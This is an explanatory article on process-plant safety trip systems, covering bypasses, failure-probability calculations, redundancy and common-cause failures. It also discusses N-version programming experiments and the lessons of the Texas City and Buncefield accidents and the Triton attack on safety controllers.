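A switch like this for every valve is expensive, especially when the control room is a mile from the plant. A cheaper option is one switch in the cabinet that cuts power to all the outputs. The part costs a dollar or two, but using it shuts down the whole plant, and somebody has to be willing to walk to the cabinet during an emergency. Sometimes a manual stop is useless because nobody could reach it in time. An overspeeding turbine, for example, can destroy itself in under a second.

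Most plants now use a button that sends its signal through the logic solver, either from a screen or over a wire. The 2016 edition allows this if the safety requirements specification provides for it, and Marszal said in July 2025 that the next edition will drop the words "independent of the logic solver". He thinks this is reasonable, because a modern SIL 3 controller would detect the kind of fault in the story and shut the plant down by itself. Other standards, such as American rules for boilers, may still require a hardwired stop.

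His argument is convincing for broken hardware but weaker for a controller running the wrong program, because the hardware can then be in perfect order and the diagnostics may detect no fault. A button wired through that controller works only if the faulty program handles it correctly, while a switch in the valve's own wire does not depend on the program.

### Bypasses and resets

Operators must sometimes disable a trip to run a plant. A trip that stops a pump at low flow would prevent the pump from starting, since there is no flow until it runs. The trip needs a bypass that ends automatically once the flow is established. Technicians also need bypasses to test or repair a sensor while the process continues. Some designers leave out the pipework for bypassing a shut-off valve because people might misuse it, but Marszal points out that nobody can then replace a failed valve without stopping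 the plant.

A trip has a PFD of 1 while it is bypassed. The tank's trip must have an average PFD of no more than 0.002, and 0.002 of a year is about 17.5 hours. If filling continued at the usual rate during bypasses, 17.5 hours of bypass a year would bring the average PFD to that limit, even if the trip never failed at any other time.

The 2003 text requires a key lock or password on each bypass switch, and an alarm or operating procedure to alert the operator when any part of the SIS is in bypass. Process alarms and the manual stop must keep working during a bypass. According to Marszal, specialists in alarm design dislike the bypass alarm requirement because it produces alarms that the operator is not supposed to act on.

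The 2016 edition has stricter rules for bypassing the trip. According to Derbyshire, it requires a maximum time for each bypass and compensating measures to keep the process safe. Generowicz adds that someone must authorise and log each bypass. Plants must also identify spare parts and keep them available, so that a bypass doesn't last for weeks while a replacement is on order. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* recommends locks or seals on the valves used to isolate instruments, and enough duplicate equipment to repair one device without losing the whole safeguard.

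When a trip with no duplicate equipment develops a dangerous fault, clause 11.3.2 of the 2003 text allows the process to continue during the repair only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the trip did. These compensating measures can be hard to find. The tank's trip reduces the risk by a factor of 500, but a person watching the level is normally credited with a factor of 10 at most, so posting someone beside the tank is not enough. The owner would do better to stop filling until the trip works again.

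Bypasses can also create a shared failure. Marszal warns that if one switch disables several devices, a single mistake can remove several layers of protection. Forcing is an unofficial form of bypass in which an engineer fixes an input or output at a chosen value regardless of what the process is doing. The 2003 text bars it from operating procedures, but Marszal found a small batch plant in the rural American South where operators opened the engineering software and forced a contact to move from each production step to the next.

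Resets need similar care, because a reset signal from the BPCS that stuck on could defeat the latching that keeps the tank's valve shut. A careful designer makes the SIS respond only to a new press of the reset button, and only after the level has returned to normal.

### Why trip logic stays simple

The 2003 text requires designers to keep a SIF's program as small and simple as possible. The program must also be testable, act within a defined time and be free of indeterminate behaviour. Restricted programming languages make this easier, and function block diagrams are the most popular of these. Marszal notes that programmers cannot allocate memory in these languages, and that controllers usually catch endless loops.

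The behaviour of the tank's trip, for example, depends on perhaps five yes-or-no questions: whether the level is above 90 per cent, whether the sensor has reported a fault, whether the trip is in bypass, whether someone has pressed reset, and whether the valve has already tripped. That gives 32 combinations, few enough for an engineer to write down the correct action for each and test them all in an afternoon, though timing and the valve itself need separate checks. An engineer can't write a comparable list for the control system, because its output depends on continuously varying measurements, adjustable settings and what happened earlier.

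This kind of complete test works for one function but not for a whole controller, because with 200 yes-or-no inputs the number of combinations has about 60 digits. Engineers can test the functions one at a time only if they have good reason to believe that the functions do not affect one another, and separation inside the controller helps give them that reason. Marszal reports that more sophisticated companies keep a spare controller and use a simulator to feed it a range of inputs before they load a new program into the plant.

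If a company wants to use a general-purpose industrial controller in a SIL 2 trip based on its past performance, clause 11.5.5.6 of the 2003 text requires a formal assessment. One condition is that the system uses neither artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration, meaning changes to its own structure while it runs. The clause does not cover controllers developed under IEC 61508, which follow that standard's rules instead.

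Once the logic is in place, the procedure for changing it discourages casual improvements. An engineer who notices that a trip should do something extra has to revise the safety requirements specification and get it approved before changing the program. Under the 2016 edition, a program change also requires an independent assessment beforehand and, as Derbyshire notes, a full validation and a proof test afterwards. Moving the trip point from 90 to 92 per cent may take weeks, while an operator can change the BPCS set point from 60 to 62 per cent in a few seconds.

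## How likely is a trip to fail, and what do shared causes do to that figure?

The tank's trip needs a PFD of at most 0.002, and its designers must show that their equipment achieves it. The calculation takes one line for a single sensor, logic solver and valve, but it gets harder with a second set of equipment because the designers must then judge how often both sets will fail together.

### One channel

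Engineers call a complete chain from sensor to valve a channel. Its safe failures cause a spurious trip, while its dangerous failures prevent it from acting on a demand. The worst dangerous failures, such as a seized valve, stay hidden until a test or a demand. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, calls these dangerous undetected failures.

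Suppose these failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and technicians carry out a proof test every τ hours. If the channel was working after the last test, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when the number is small. The chance climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is half the final value:

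PFD of one channel = λτ ÷ 2

A channel that fails at a rate of 0.000001 an hour, or once in 114 years, and is tested every year (8,760 hours) has a 0.00876 chance of failing during the year. Its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0044, so it would miss about one demand in 228.

That isn't good enough for the tank. Testing every 4,000 hours (five and a half months) would bring the figure down to 0.002, but the formula assumes that the trip stays in service during tests. If each test takes eight hours and petrol keeps flowing in with the trip bypassed, testing adds 8 ÷ 4,000 = 0.002, for a total of 0.004. With these numbers, no interval gives a lower total, because more frequent tests would add more bypass time than they would cut from the time with a hidden failure. The owner should test between deliveries, when the tank is not filling.

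### What a proof test misses

A technician might test the tank's trip by sending the logic solver an electrical signal that imitates a high level and watching the valve close. This test would not reveal a float jammed in its guide, or a valve that closes but leaks. Proof test coverage is the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals. The failures it misses accumulate until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment.

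If the yearly test finds 90 per cent of the hidden failures and the overhaul comes every ten years, the PFD is 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0083. The 10 per cent of failures that the test misses contribute slightly more to this figure than the other 90 per cent, because each one stays in place ten times as long. An earlier handbook on SINTEF's PDS method for calculating the reliability of safety systems (SINTEF, 2010) has separate terms for failures that tests cannot find and for time out of service, both of which λτ ÷ 2 leaves out.

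Automatic self-tests help where they can reach the fault. The share of dangerous failures they detect is called diagnostic coverage. If a channel has four dangerous failures per million hours and the self-tests detect three, one per million hours remains hidden, which is the rate used above. If technicians repair each detected failure within a day, those three add only about 0.00007 (0.000003 × 24) to the probability that the channel fails when needed.

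Diagnostics work well for electronics, which can check their own memory and signals thousands of times a day. A shut-off valve is harder to check because it normally stays open, and closing it interrupts the process. Some plants partly close the valve and reopen it, which shows that it isn't stuck but not that it will seal.

### Adding a second channel

Suppose the owner installs a second sensor, logic solver and valve, with the two valves one after the other in the inlet pipe so that either can stop the flow. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting, or 1oo2. The trip now fails only if both channels have failed. If they have nothing in common, the chance of that at time t is (λt)², and its average over the test interval is:

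PFD of two independent channels = (λτ)² ÷ 3

With the same rate and yearly tests, this comes to 0.000026, which is 171 times lower than the figure for one channel, 0.0044. Squaring 0.0044 gives 0.000019, which is too low because when technicians test both channels on the same day, both are most likely to have failed just before the next test.

An improvement of 171 times would lift a SIL 2 trip to the PFD of SIL 4 for the price of some duplicate equipment. Real plants do not get this, because some causes, such as deposits or a technician's mistake, disable both channels. The usual way to account for this is the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe. It splits each channel's failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The shared part behaves like a single channel, however many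 channels there are:

PFD of two channels = ((1 − β)λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

If 10 per cent of failures are shared, the independent part of the PFD is 0.00002 and the shared part is 0.00044, for a total of 0.00046. The second channel now improves the figure about 9.5 times instead of 171 times. The total would still be well within the tank's target, but about 95 per cent of it comes from shared causes, which duplication does not reduce.

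Adding a third identical channel, with any one of the three able to trip, lowers the total only from 0.00046 to 0.00044. More copies cannot lower it below the contribution from shared failures, so at 10 per cent sharing, copying can reduce the figure by at most a factor of ten compared with a single channel. The owner would gain more by reducing the shared part, for example by choosing valves of different designs or having different people maintain them. Testing two channels six months apart also helps, if a technician who finds a fault in one immediately checks the other for the same fault. A shared failure then stays hidden for three months on average instead of six, which halves its contribution.

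Duplication also has to cover the component that causes most of the failures. Suppose the valve accounts for 60 per cent of a single channel's hidden failures, the sensor for 30 and the logic solver for 10. Tripling the sensors but keeping a single valve lowers the PFD only from 0.0044 to about 0.0032, which still misses the tank's target.

### Voting and spurious trips

With 1oo2 voting, either channel can also stop the process by mistake. Designers can prevent most of these stoppages by requiring both channels to agree (2oo2), but then a hidden failure in either one disables the trip. Two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) is the common compromise. It fails on a demand if any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so its PFD without shared causes is three times that of 1oo2, or (λτ)².

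The table compares the schemes at the same rate of hidden failures as before. It assumes that each channel also has ten safe failures per million hours. For 2oo2 and 2oo3 voting, it assumes that technicians take no more than 24 hours to repair a channel that is falsely calling for a trip. In the last two columns, 10 per cent of failures affect every channel at once.

| Voting | PFD, nothing shared | PFD, 10% shared | Spurious trips, 10% shared |
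|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | Once in 11 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.000026 | 0.00046 | Once in 6 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.0087 | 0.0083 | Once in about 110 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.000077 | 0.00050 | Once in about 110 years |
| 1oo3 | 0.0000002 | 0.00044 | Once in 4 years |

On these figures, 2oo3 gives up very little protection compared with 1oo2 and nearly eliminates spurious trips. Shared causes also limit the reduction in spurious trips. If the three channels had nothing in common, two of them would give false signals within the same 24 hours only about once in 8,000 years. Shared causes, such as a voltage dip that upsets all three sensors, shorten that interval to about a century.

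The simple beta-factor model somewhat underestimates the PFD of 2oo3. It assumes that a shared cause disables all three channels, but disabling two is enough to make the trip fail, and a shared cause may do only that. This can happen to any of three pairs. If every shared cause disabled exactly two channels, the PFD of 2oo3 would be about 0.0014 instead of 0.0005. SINTEF therefore multiplies the shared-cause part of the PFD by a correction factor that depends on the voting scheme.

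A company has to weigh missed trips against spurious ones when choosing between the schemes. For the tank, where a spurious trip is only a nuisance, 1oo2 is reasonable. Large continuous plants, which are expensive to restart, often use three sensors. They seldom use three valves, because a 2oo3 valve arrangement needs complicated pipework.

### Assumed rates and field data

All these results depend on λ, and an engineer at a new plant has no failures to count. According to Ottermo and colleagues, clause 11.9.3 of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 requires credible and traceable reliability data based on field experience with similar devices in a similar environment. Some of the best public data come from the Norwegian offshore industry, whose companies report their routine test results to the regulator, Havtil. Havtil's summary for 2025, published in 2026, compares the share of failed tests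 with the industry's own norms.

| Equipment | Failed tests, 2025 | Long-term average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, leakage | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Deluge valves | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |

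The detectors comfortably meet their norm, while most of the valves do not. The long-term averages start in 2005, or in 2007 for the riser valves. Riser valves isolate a platform from its pipelines, blowdown valves release gas from the process, and deluge valves release firewater.

The chance of a hidden failure rises to λτ by the end of the interval, when the test takes place, so the average PFD is about half the share of failed tests. A riser valve that fails to close in 1.3 per cent of tests therefore has an average PFD of about 0.0065. That is more than three times the tank's whole allowance of 0.002, even without counting the sensor. The comparison is rough, because a petrol tank's valve works in milder conditions than one at sea, but it shows that a rate of one hidden failure per million hours is not especially pessimistic.

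The averages also hide large differences between sites. In 2025, 9 of the 70 facilities that tested riser valves were above the norm, and 33 had a long-term average above it. Late maintenance also raises the PFD, because it lengthens τ. If the tank's yearly test slipped to 18 months, the PFD of its single channel would rise from 0.0044 to 0.0066. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled in 2025 to its highest level since 2015, although the backlog for safety-critical work fell somewhat.

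Test results alone can make equipment look more reliable than it is. Ottermo and colleagues point out that the regulator's figures normally leave out failures that people discover between tests, such as a valve that sticks during an ordinary shutdown. Their handbook draws mainly on maintenance records from 54 facilities, covering more than 3 billion hours of operation for equipment above the sea surface. Specialists read and classified about 30,000 notifications and work orders. For some subsea equipment, the handbook also uses OREDA, a project in which oil companies pool their failure data.

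The evidence is weakest for logic solvers. These fail so rarely that Ottermo and colleagues had limited operating data and relied on expert judgement and manufacturers' figures. Manufacturers may base those figures on an analysis of each component or on laboratory tests, neither of which accounts for technicians' mistakes or dirty process fluid.

Field data have changed the estimates of β considerably. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, looking for devices of the same type that had failed from the same cause within a limited time. Of 279 hidden dangerous failures in shutdown valves, 68 involved a shared cause. The resulting β was 12 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent assumed in SINTEF's 2013 handbook. β rose from 5 to 20 per cent for fire dampers and from 6 to 15 per cent for process transmitters, which include level sensors.

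These factors are lower than the raw shares (68 of 279 is 24 per cent), presumably because a cause that affects several valves on a platform need not affect both valves of a given pair. In the worked example, raising β from 5 to 12 per cent still increases the PFD of two channels from 0.00024 to 0.00055, and at 20 per cent it is 0.00089. A designer who used the old values would have claimed more than twice the protection the plant was getting. Some installations had no shared failures in certain equipment groups, while others had a great many, so a general average may be badly wrong for a particular site.

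For this reason, *IS/IEC 61511-2* recommends that plants periodically compare the failure and demand rates they assumed with the actual rates. If the equipment fails more often than expected, the design may need to change, and if demands are more frequent, the trip may need a higher SIL. But a single site collects failure data slowly. Ten valves that each fail once in 114 years will produce about one failure in 11 years, so the owner of a few tanks has to rely on other people's data for a long time.

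### Minimum redundancy and systematic failures

Because failure rates are so uncertain, the standard requires a minimum hardware fault tolerance in addition to a low enough calculated PFD. This tolerance is the number of dangerous hardware failures a function can suffer and still work. It is zero for a single channel or 2oo2, and one for 1oo2 or 2oo3. Under the 2016 edition, a trip that seldom has to act can meet SIL 1 or SIL 2 with a tolerance of zero, but SIL 3 needs one and SIL 4 needs two. An engineer therefore cannot claim SIL 3 for a single channel, even if a supplier's low failure rate gives a calculated PFD of 0.0008.

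Neither the PFD nor the fault tolerance properly accounts for systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, design, software or procedures. The formulas assume that working equipment fails at random moments. A programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure every time its triggering condition arises, and only then, so a proof test that doesn't create that condition will miss the error every year. As with voting processors, a second copy of the program doesn't help, because it contains the same error.

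In practice, failure rates based on field data include some systematic failures as well as random ones. If a valve jams because somebody specified the wrong material, the maintenance record just shows a jammed valve. Ottermo and colleagues estimate how much of each rate comes from random hardware faults and attribute the rest to systematic causes. This works only for errors that recur across many similar devices, so it doesn't cover a mistake in the trip logic that one engineer wrote for one tank.

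For those mistakes, the standards prescribe reviews, simple programs, restricted languages, independent assessment, and tests against the specification. The methods become stricter as the SIL rises. IEC 61508 grades a device's systematic capability from 1 to 4 according to how rigorously its makers avoided such mistakes. Engineers sometimes confuse this grade with the SIL the plant requires. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the next edition of Part 2 clarifies the difference and adds requirements on common cause failures and diagnostics.

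But nobody knows how much a given method reduces the PFD. Testers can sometimes measure a program's reliability directly. If it handles about 1,500 realistic, randomly chosen demands without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its PFD is below 0.002. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the PFD claimed, so a PFD of 0.00001 takes about 300,000. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, the target may be one failure in a billion hours, and the same confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at that level. They also reject the shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying the failure probabilities.

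### Twenty-seven versions of one program

That shortcut is called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that separate programmers would make different mistakes, so that software could benefit from redundancy as hardware does.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, for part of a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with one another. Each version had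 to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it was accepted. Each got a different set of tests so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

Twenty-seven versions passed, and Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared the version's 241 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

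But the 27 versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. At least two versions were wrong on 1,255 inputs, compared with an expected 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Sharing a university did not explain the joint failures, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programmers from both universities.

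One of these faults concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle the points form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees depending on which point lies in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

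They concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for this program, and that predictions based on it may be too optimistic. They did not claim that using several versions was useless. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40, a 17-fold improvement. Given the individual failure counts, independent failures would have produced about one wrong majority in a million. Shared faults therefore made the improvement far smaller than independence would have given, much as they did for the two valves.

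Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual process and classroom programmers, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. In one of their own studies, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. They argued that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults Knight and Leveson found.

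In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in any of the critics' studies that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input and a voter compares only their outputs. The critics' study had not reported how often its versions failed together, but a later NASA experiment did. It ran 20 versions on 921,000 inputs, used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and had one of the critics on the team. The versions' failures were again not independent.

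Knight and Leveson clearly had the better argument about independence. Their critics may still be right that a stricter process would leave fewer faults of every kind, which would be worth having. The use of student programmers may also explain the high failure rates, since Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers had much lower ones. But better programmers do not make the failures independent, and neither does using AI agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by coding agents and found 429 coincident failures, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

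### Why separate teams fail together

A year before the 1986 paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why this should happen. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on it. θ is near zero for an easy input and high for a difficult one.

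Choose one programmer and one input at random, and the probability of failure is the average of θ. Now choose two programmers separately. On a given input, the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that two versions fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if no one copied anyone else's work.

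Suppose that no programmer's version of a program fails on 999 inputs in 1,000, and 40 per cent of versions fail on the remaining one. A single version then fails on 0.0004 of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.00000016 of inputs. The true figure is 0.001 × 0.4² = 0.00016, a thousand times higher, because all the failures fall on the same input. Majority voting among three versions hardly helps, since it fails on 0.00035 of inputs. If 60 per cent of versions failed on the difficult input, voting would fail more often than a single version, because the majority would usually be wrong on that input.

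Eckhardt and Lee worked through a less extreme case, in which a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs and no input causes more than a tenth of the programmers' versions to fail. A designer who assumed that versions fail independently would order five to get below one failure in a billion runs, but the model requires 17. Nobody had measured the distribution of difficulty, so they had to invent one. The 17 is therefore only an illustration, though the formula doesn't depend on the distribution they chose.

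The same reasoning applies to hardware. Two shut-off valves may each have a low chance of sticking on a mild day and a much higher one in a hard frost. Even if nothing connects them, they will both stick at once more often than multiplying their average failure rates would predict. The beta factor combines the effects of all such conditions into one number, which simplifies calculation but hides which conditions are responsible.

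The model also suggests a remedy, which is to develop the versions by deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together even less often than independent ones would. A float and a radar sensor at the tank come close to this, because sludge affects the float and foam affects the radar.

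Engineers can look for such pairs of sensors because they know much about how floats and radars fail. With software, they seldom know in advance which inputs will be difficult, or for which teams. Using different methods also doesn't protect against an error in the specification that all the teams receive. If the specification mistakenly sets the tank's trip point at 99 per cent, every version that follows it correctly will act too late.

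## What do accidents and a cyberattack show about trip systems?

The PFD formulas describe a trip that is correctly specified, properly installed and kept in service. Accident investigators often find that one of these conditions was not met.

### Thirty-four control failures

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tried to sort such failures by the project stage at which they began. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) covers 34 incidents in which control systems went wrong, 12 of them in detail, and its analysis has not changed since the first edition in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a summary on a trade site for facilities managers, lists what happened in those 12: people were crushed or trapped, someone lost a limb, gas and acid escaped, a drilling rig listed and a radiation shield malfunctioned.

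The summary also gives the share of incidents by primary cause. The last column below converts the percentages back into incidents.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

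FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control system failures are built in before operation begins, counting only those from specification and design. Including installation and commissioning raises the share to 22 of the 34, or nearly two-thirds.

But these incidents are not a random sample. The booklet is mainly meant to raise awareness, and HSE uses cases with obvious defects that people could have prevented. The collection probably has too few accidents with obscure causes, because they would make poor lessons. Many of the cases also involve machines rather than chemical processes, and control systems in general rather than trips.

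The sample is small, too. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 at random, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 61 per cent, and the share for later changes from 10 to 37 per cent. Those ranges overlap, so it isn't certain which share is larger. Because the analysis predates IEC 61508, it can't show whether the standard has since made bad specifications rarer.

The study shows that bad specifications have caused more than a few real accidents. Bad specifications are systematic failures, which a calculated PFD mostly leaves out, and a trip that nobody specified has no PFD.

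### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The 52-metre tower separated a hydrocarbon mixture into a light and a heavy product. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the day.

The tower had one level transmitter, which covered a 1.5-metre span near the bottom, and two high-level alarms. The first alarm used the transmitter's signal and came on at 72 per cent of the span. The second had its own switch, set at about 78 per cent, or 2.4 metres above the base.

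During the night, an operator filled the tower until the transmitter read 99 per cent. The first alarm came on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the accident. Nobody noticed that the second alarm never sounded.

The day shift started pumping again at 9:51 a.m. The control board operator kept the outlet valve for the heavy product closed after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. For three hours, liquid flowed in at about 20,000 barrels a day and little or none flowed out, but the transmitter showed the level falling.

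| Time | Transmitter reading | Height this implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, after filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell because the transmitter measured level by the buoyant force on a weight in the liquid. Once liquid covered the weight completely, a further rise in level did not change that force, but a drop in density reduced it. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading went down. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, and he took the silence of the second alarm as confirmation.

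At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the outside. Its weight tripled the pressure at the bottom of the pipe, and three relief valves opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling diesel pickup probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, and the losses exceeded $1.5 billion. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum.

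An automatic shutdown on high level might have stopped this, but the tower had none. Preventing an overfill depended on the operator, who had no working measurement of the level. CSB recommends redundant instruments and a high-reliability SIS for towers where overfilling could have severe consequences. HSE had already recommended an automatic device, such as a shutdown of the feed, after operators at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, overfilled a tower in 1994 and caused an explosion.

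Wiring the second alarm's switch to a feed valve would not have been enough, because the switch was broken and set too low. Operators routinely exceeded its 2.4-metre setting during startups because they feared losing the flow out of the bottom if the level dropped. A trip at that height would have interrupted repeated startups, and the operators would soon have wanted a bypass. A useful trip needed a sensor further up, for example at 20 metres, where it would have acted about two hours before liquid reached the top.

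Operators feared losing flow partly because of another trip, on the furnace. It cut off the fuel when flow fell too far, because low flow could overheat the furnace tubes. Operators told the CSB that they kept the tower level well above the 50 per cent in the procedure because a loss of flow would shut down the furnace and end the startup. The furnace trip therefore gave them a reason to overfill the tower, which had no trip of its own.

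The relief valves opened as intended and relieved the pressure in the tower, but the liquid they released did not go to a flare system, which would have caught it in a suitably sized vessel and burned off the gas. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit had asked whether to make it large enough to serve this unit too. The refinery manager kept to the original project, and the smaller line saved $150,000.

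People at the plant already knew about the faulty instruments. Operators had reported the level transmitter as inaccurate before the startup, and supervisors put off the repair until afterwards. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. On the day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians there was no time to finish checking the alarms, then initialled the checks as complete. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) calculated from the company's records would therefore have been much lower than the alarms' actual PFD.

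The operator could in principle have caught the error from the flow readings. The outflow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day, but even at that rate the tower was gaining nearly 16,000 barrels a day. In a tower 3.8 metres wide, that would raise the level by roughly 9 metres an hour if nothing left at the top. However, the two flows appeared on different screens, the system did not calculate the difference, and nobody had trained him to do so. He was also running two other process units. BP had estimated that running all three would take 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in routine operation.

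### Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, had a separate high-level switch. Late on 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to one of its tanks. At about three in the morning the tank's gauge stuck, as it had 14 times since the end of August. The display stayed at around two-thirds full while the tank kept filling, so the alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. This is almost exactly the fault in the petrol tank example, and the kind of demand a separate trip is meant to meet.

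The switch should have sounded an alarm and shut off the delivery, but it did nothing. Petrol began to run down the side of the tank shortly after half past five. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour spread beyond the site and exploded at 6:01 a.m. The blast injured 43 people but killed nobody, largely because it was early on a Sunday and the surrounding offices were almost empty. The fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks and burned for five days.

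The official British investigation found that the switch failed because a padlock was missing. Technicians tested the switch with a lever, which the padlock had to hold in its working position afterwards. The people who installed and operated the switch thought the padlock was a security measure and left it off, so after a test the switch could no longer respond to a high level.

This doesn't fit the usual formula, in which testing more often lowers the PFD. Suppose one test in 100 leaves the tank's trip disabled, and the next test puts it right. The trip is then out of action 1 per cent of the time, however short the interval between tests. That adds 0.01 to its PFD, five times the tank's whole allowance of 0.002. Redesigning the switch, or having a second person check it after each test, would reduce this part of the PFD.

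Buncefield also shows why HSE's table should be read with care. The accident could go in any of three rows, depending on whether an analyst blames the design of a switch that fails without its padlock, the installers who left the padlock off, or the operators who never learned what it was for.

The two accidents call for different remedies. The owner at Texas City needed to install a trip, while the owner at Buncefield already had the hardware but had no reliable way of knowing that it was not working. People at both sites took silence from a safety device as a sign that conditions were normal, although a device that is not working is also silent.

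### An attack on the safety controllers

In August 2017, malicious software caused a fault in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down. Investigators named the software Triton or Trisis. This was the first publicly known attack on an SIS. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes the attack.

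The attackers had been inside the company's office network for at least a year before they gained access to the safety system. They then tried to alter the controllers' software in a way that could have let the plant keep running in an unsafe condition. One of the controllers' internal checks failed, and the SIS took the process to a safe state.

Nobody has reported that the process was in danger at that moment, so engineers would call this a spurious trip. It eventually exposed the attack, but the specialists who supported the safety system did not recognise the problem as a security matter, and the company called in security experts only after repeated failures.

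The fail-safe design clearly helped, but it is less clear how reassuring that is, because the controllers stopped the plant only because of an error in the altered code. As Jeffries and colleagues point out, the attackers presumably did not mean to fail, and researchers have since shown in test environments that the attackers' software could do what it was built for.

In 2018, the security company Mandiant attributed the software to a Russian government research institute. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in October 2020. In March 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment accusing Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, of designing and deploying the software.

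The plant had separate safety controllers, but according to Jeffries and colleagues, the owner had not properly isolated their network and let people program the controllers when they should not have been able to. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, adds that the controller's key switch was in the "program" position while the plant was running. The attackers would have been much less likely to succeed if the switch had been in the "run" position.

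According to Dragos, owners connect the control system and the SIS because a common network saves on wiring and support and lets operators see readings from the safety sensors on their ordinary screens. Plants often have more connections than is ideal, and sometimes more than their operators know about. On such a network, an intruder who gets into the control system may be able to attack the SIS directly.

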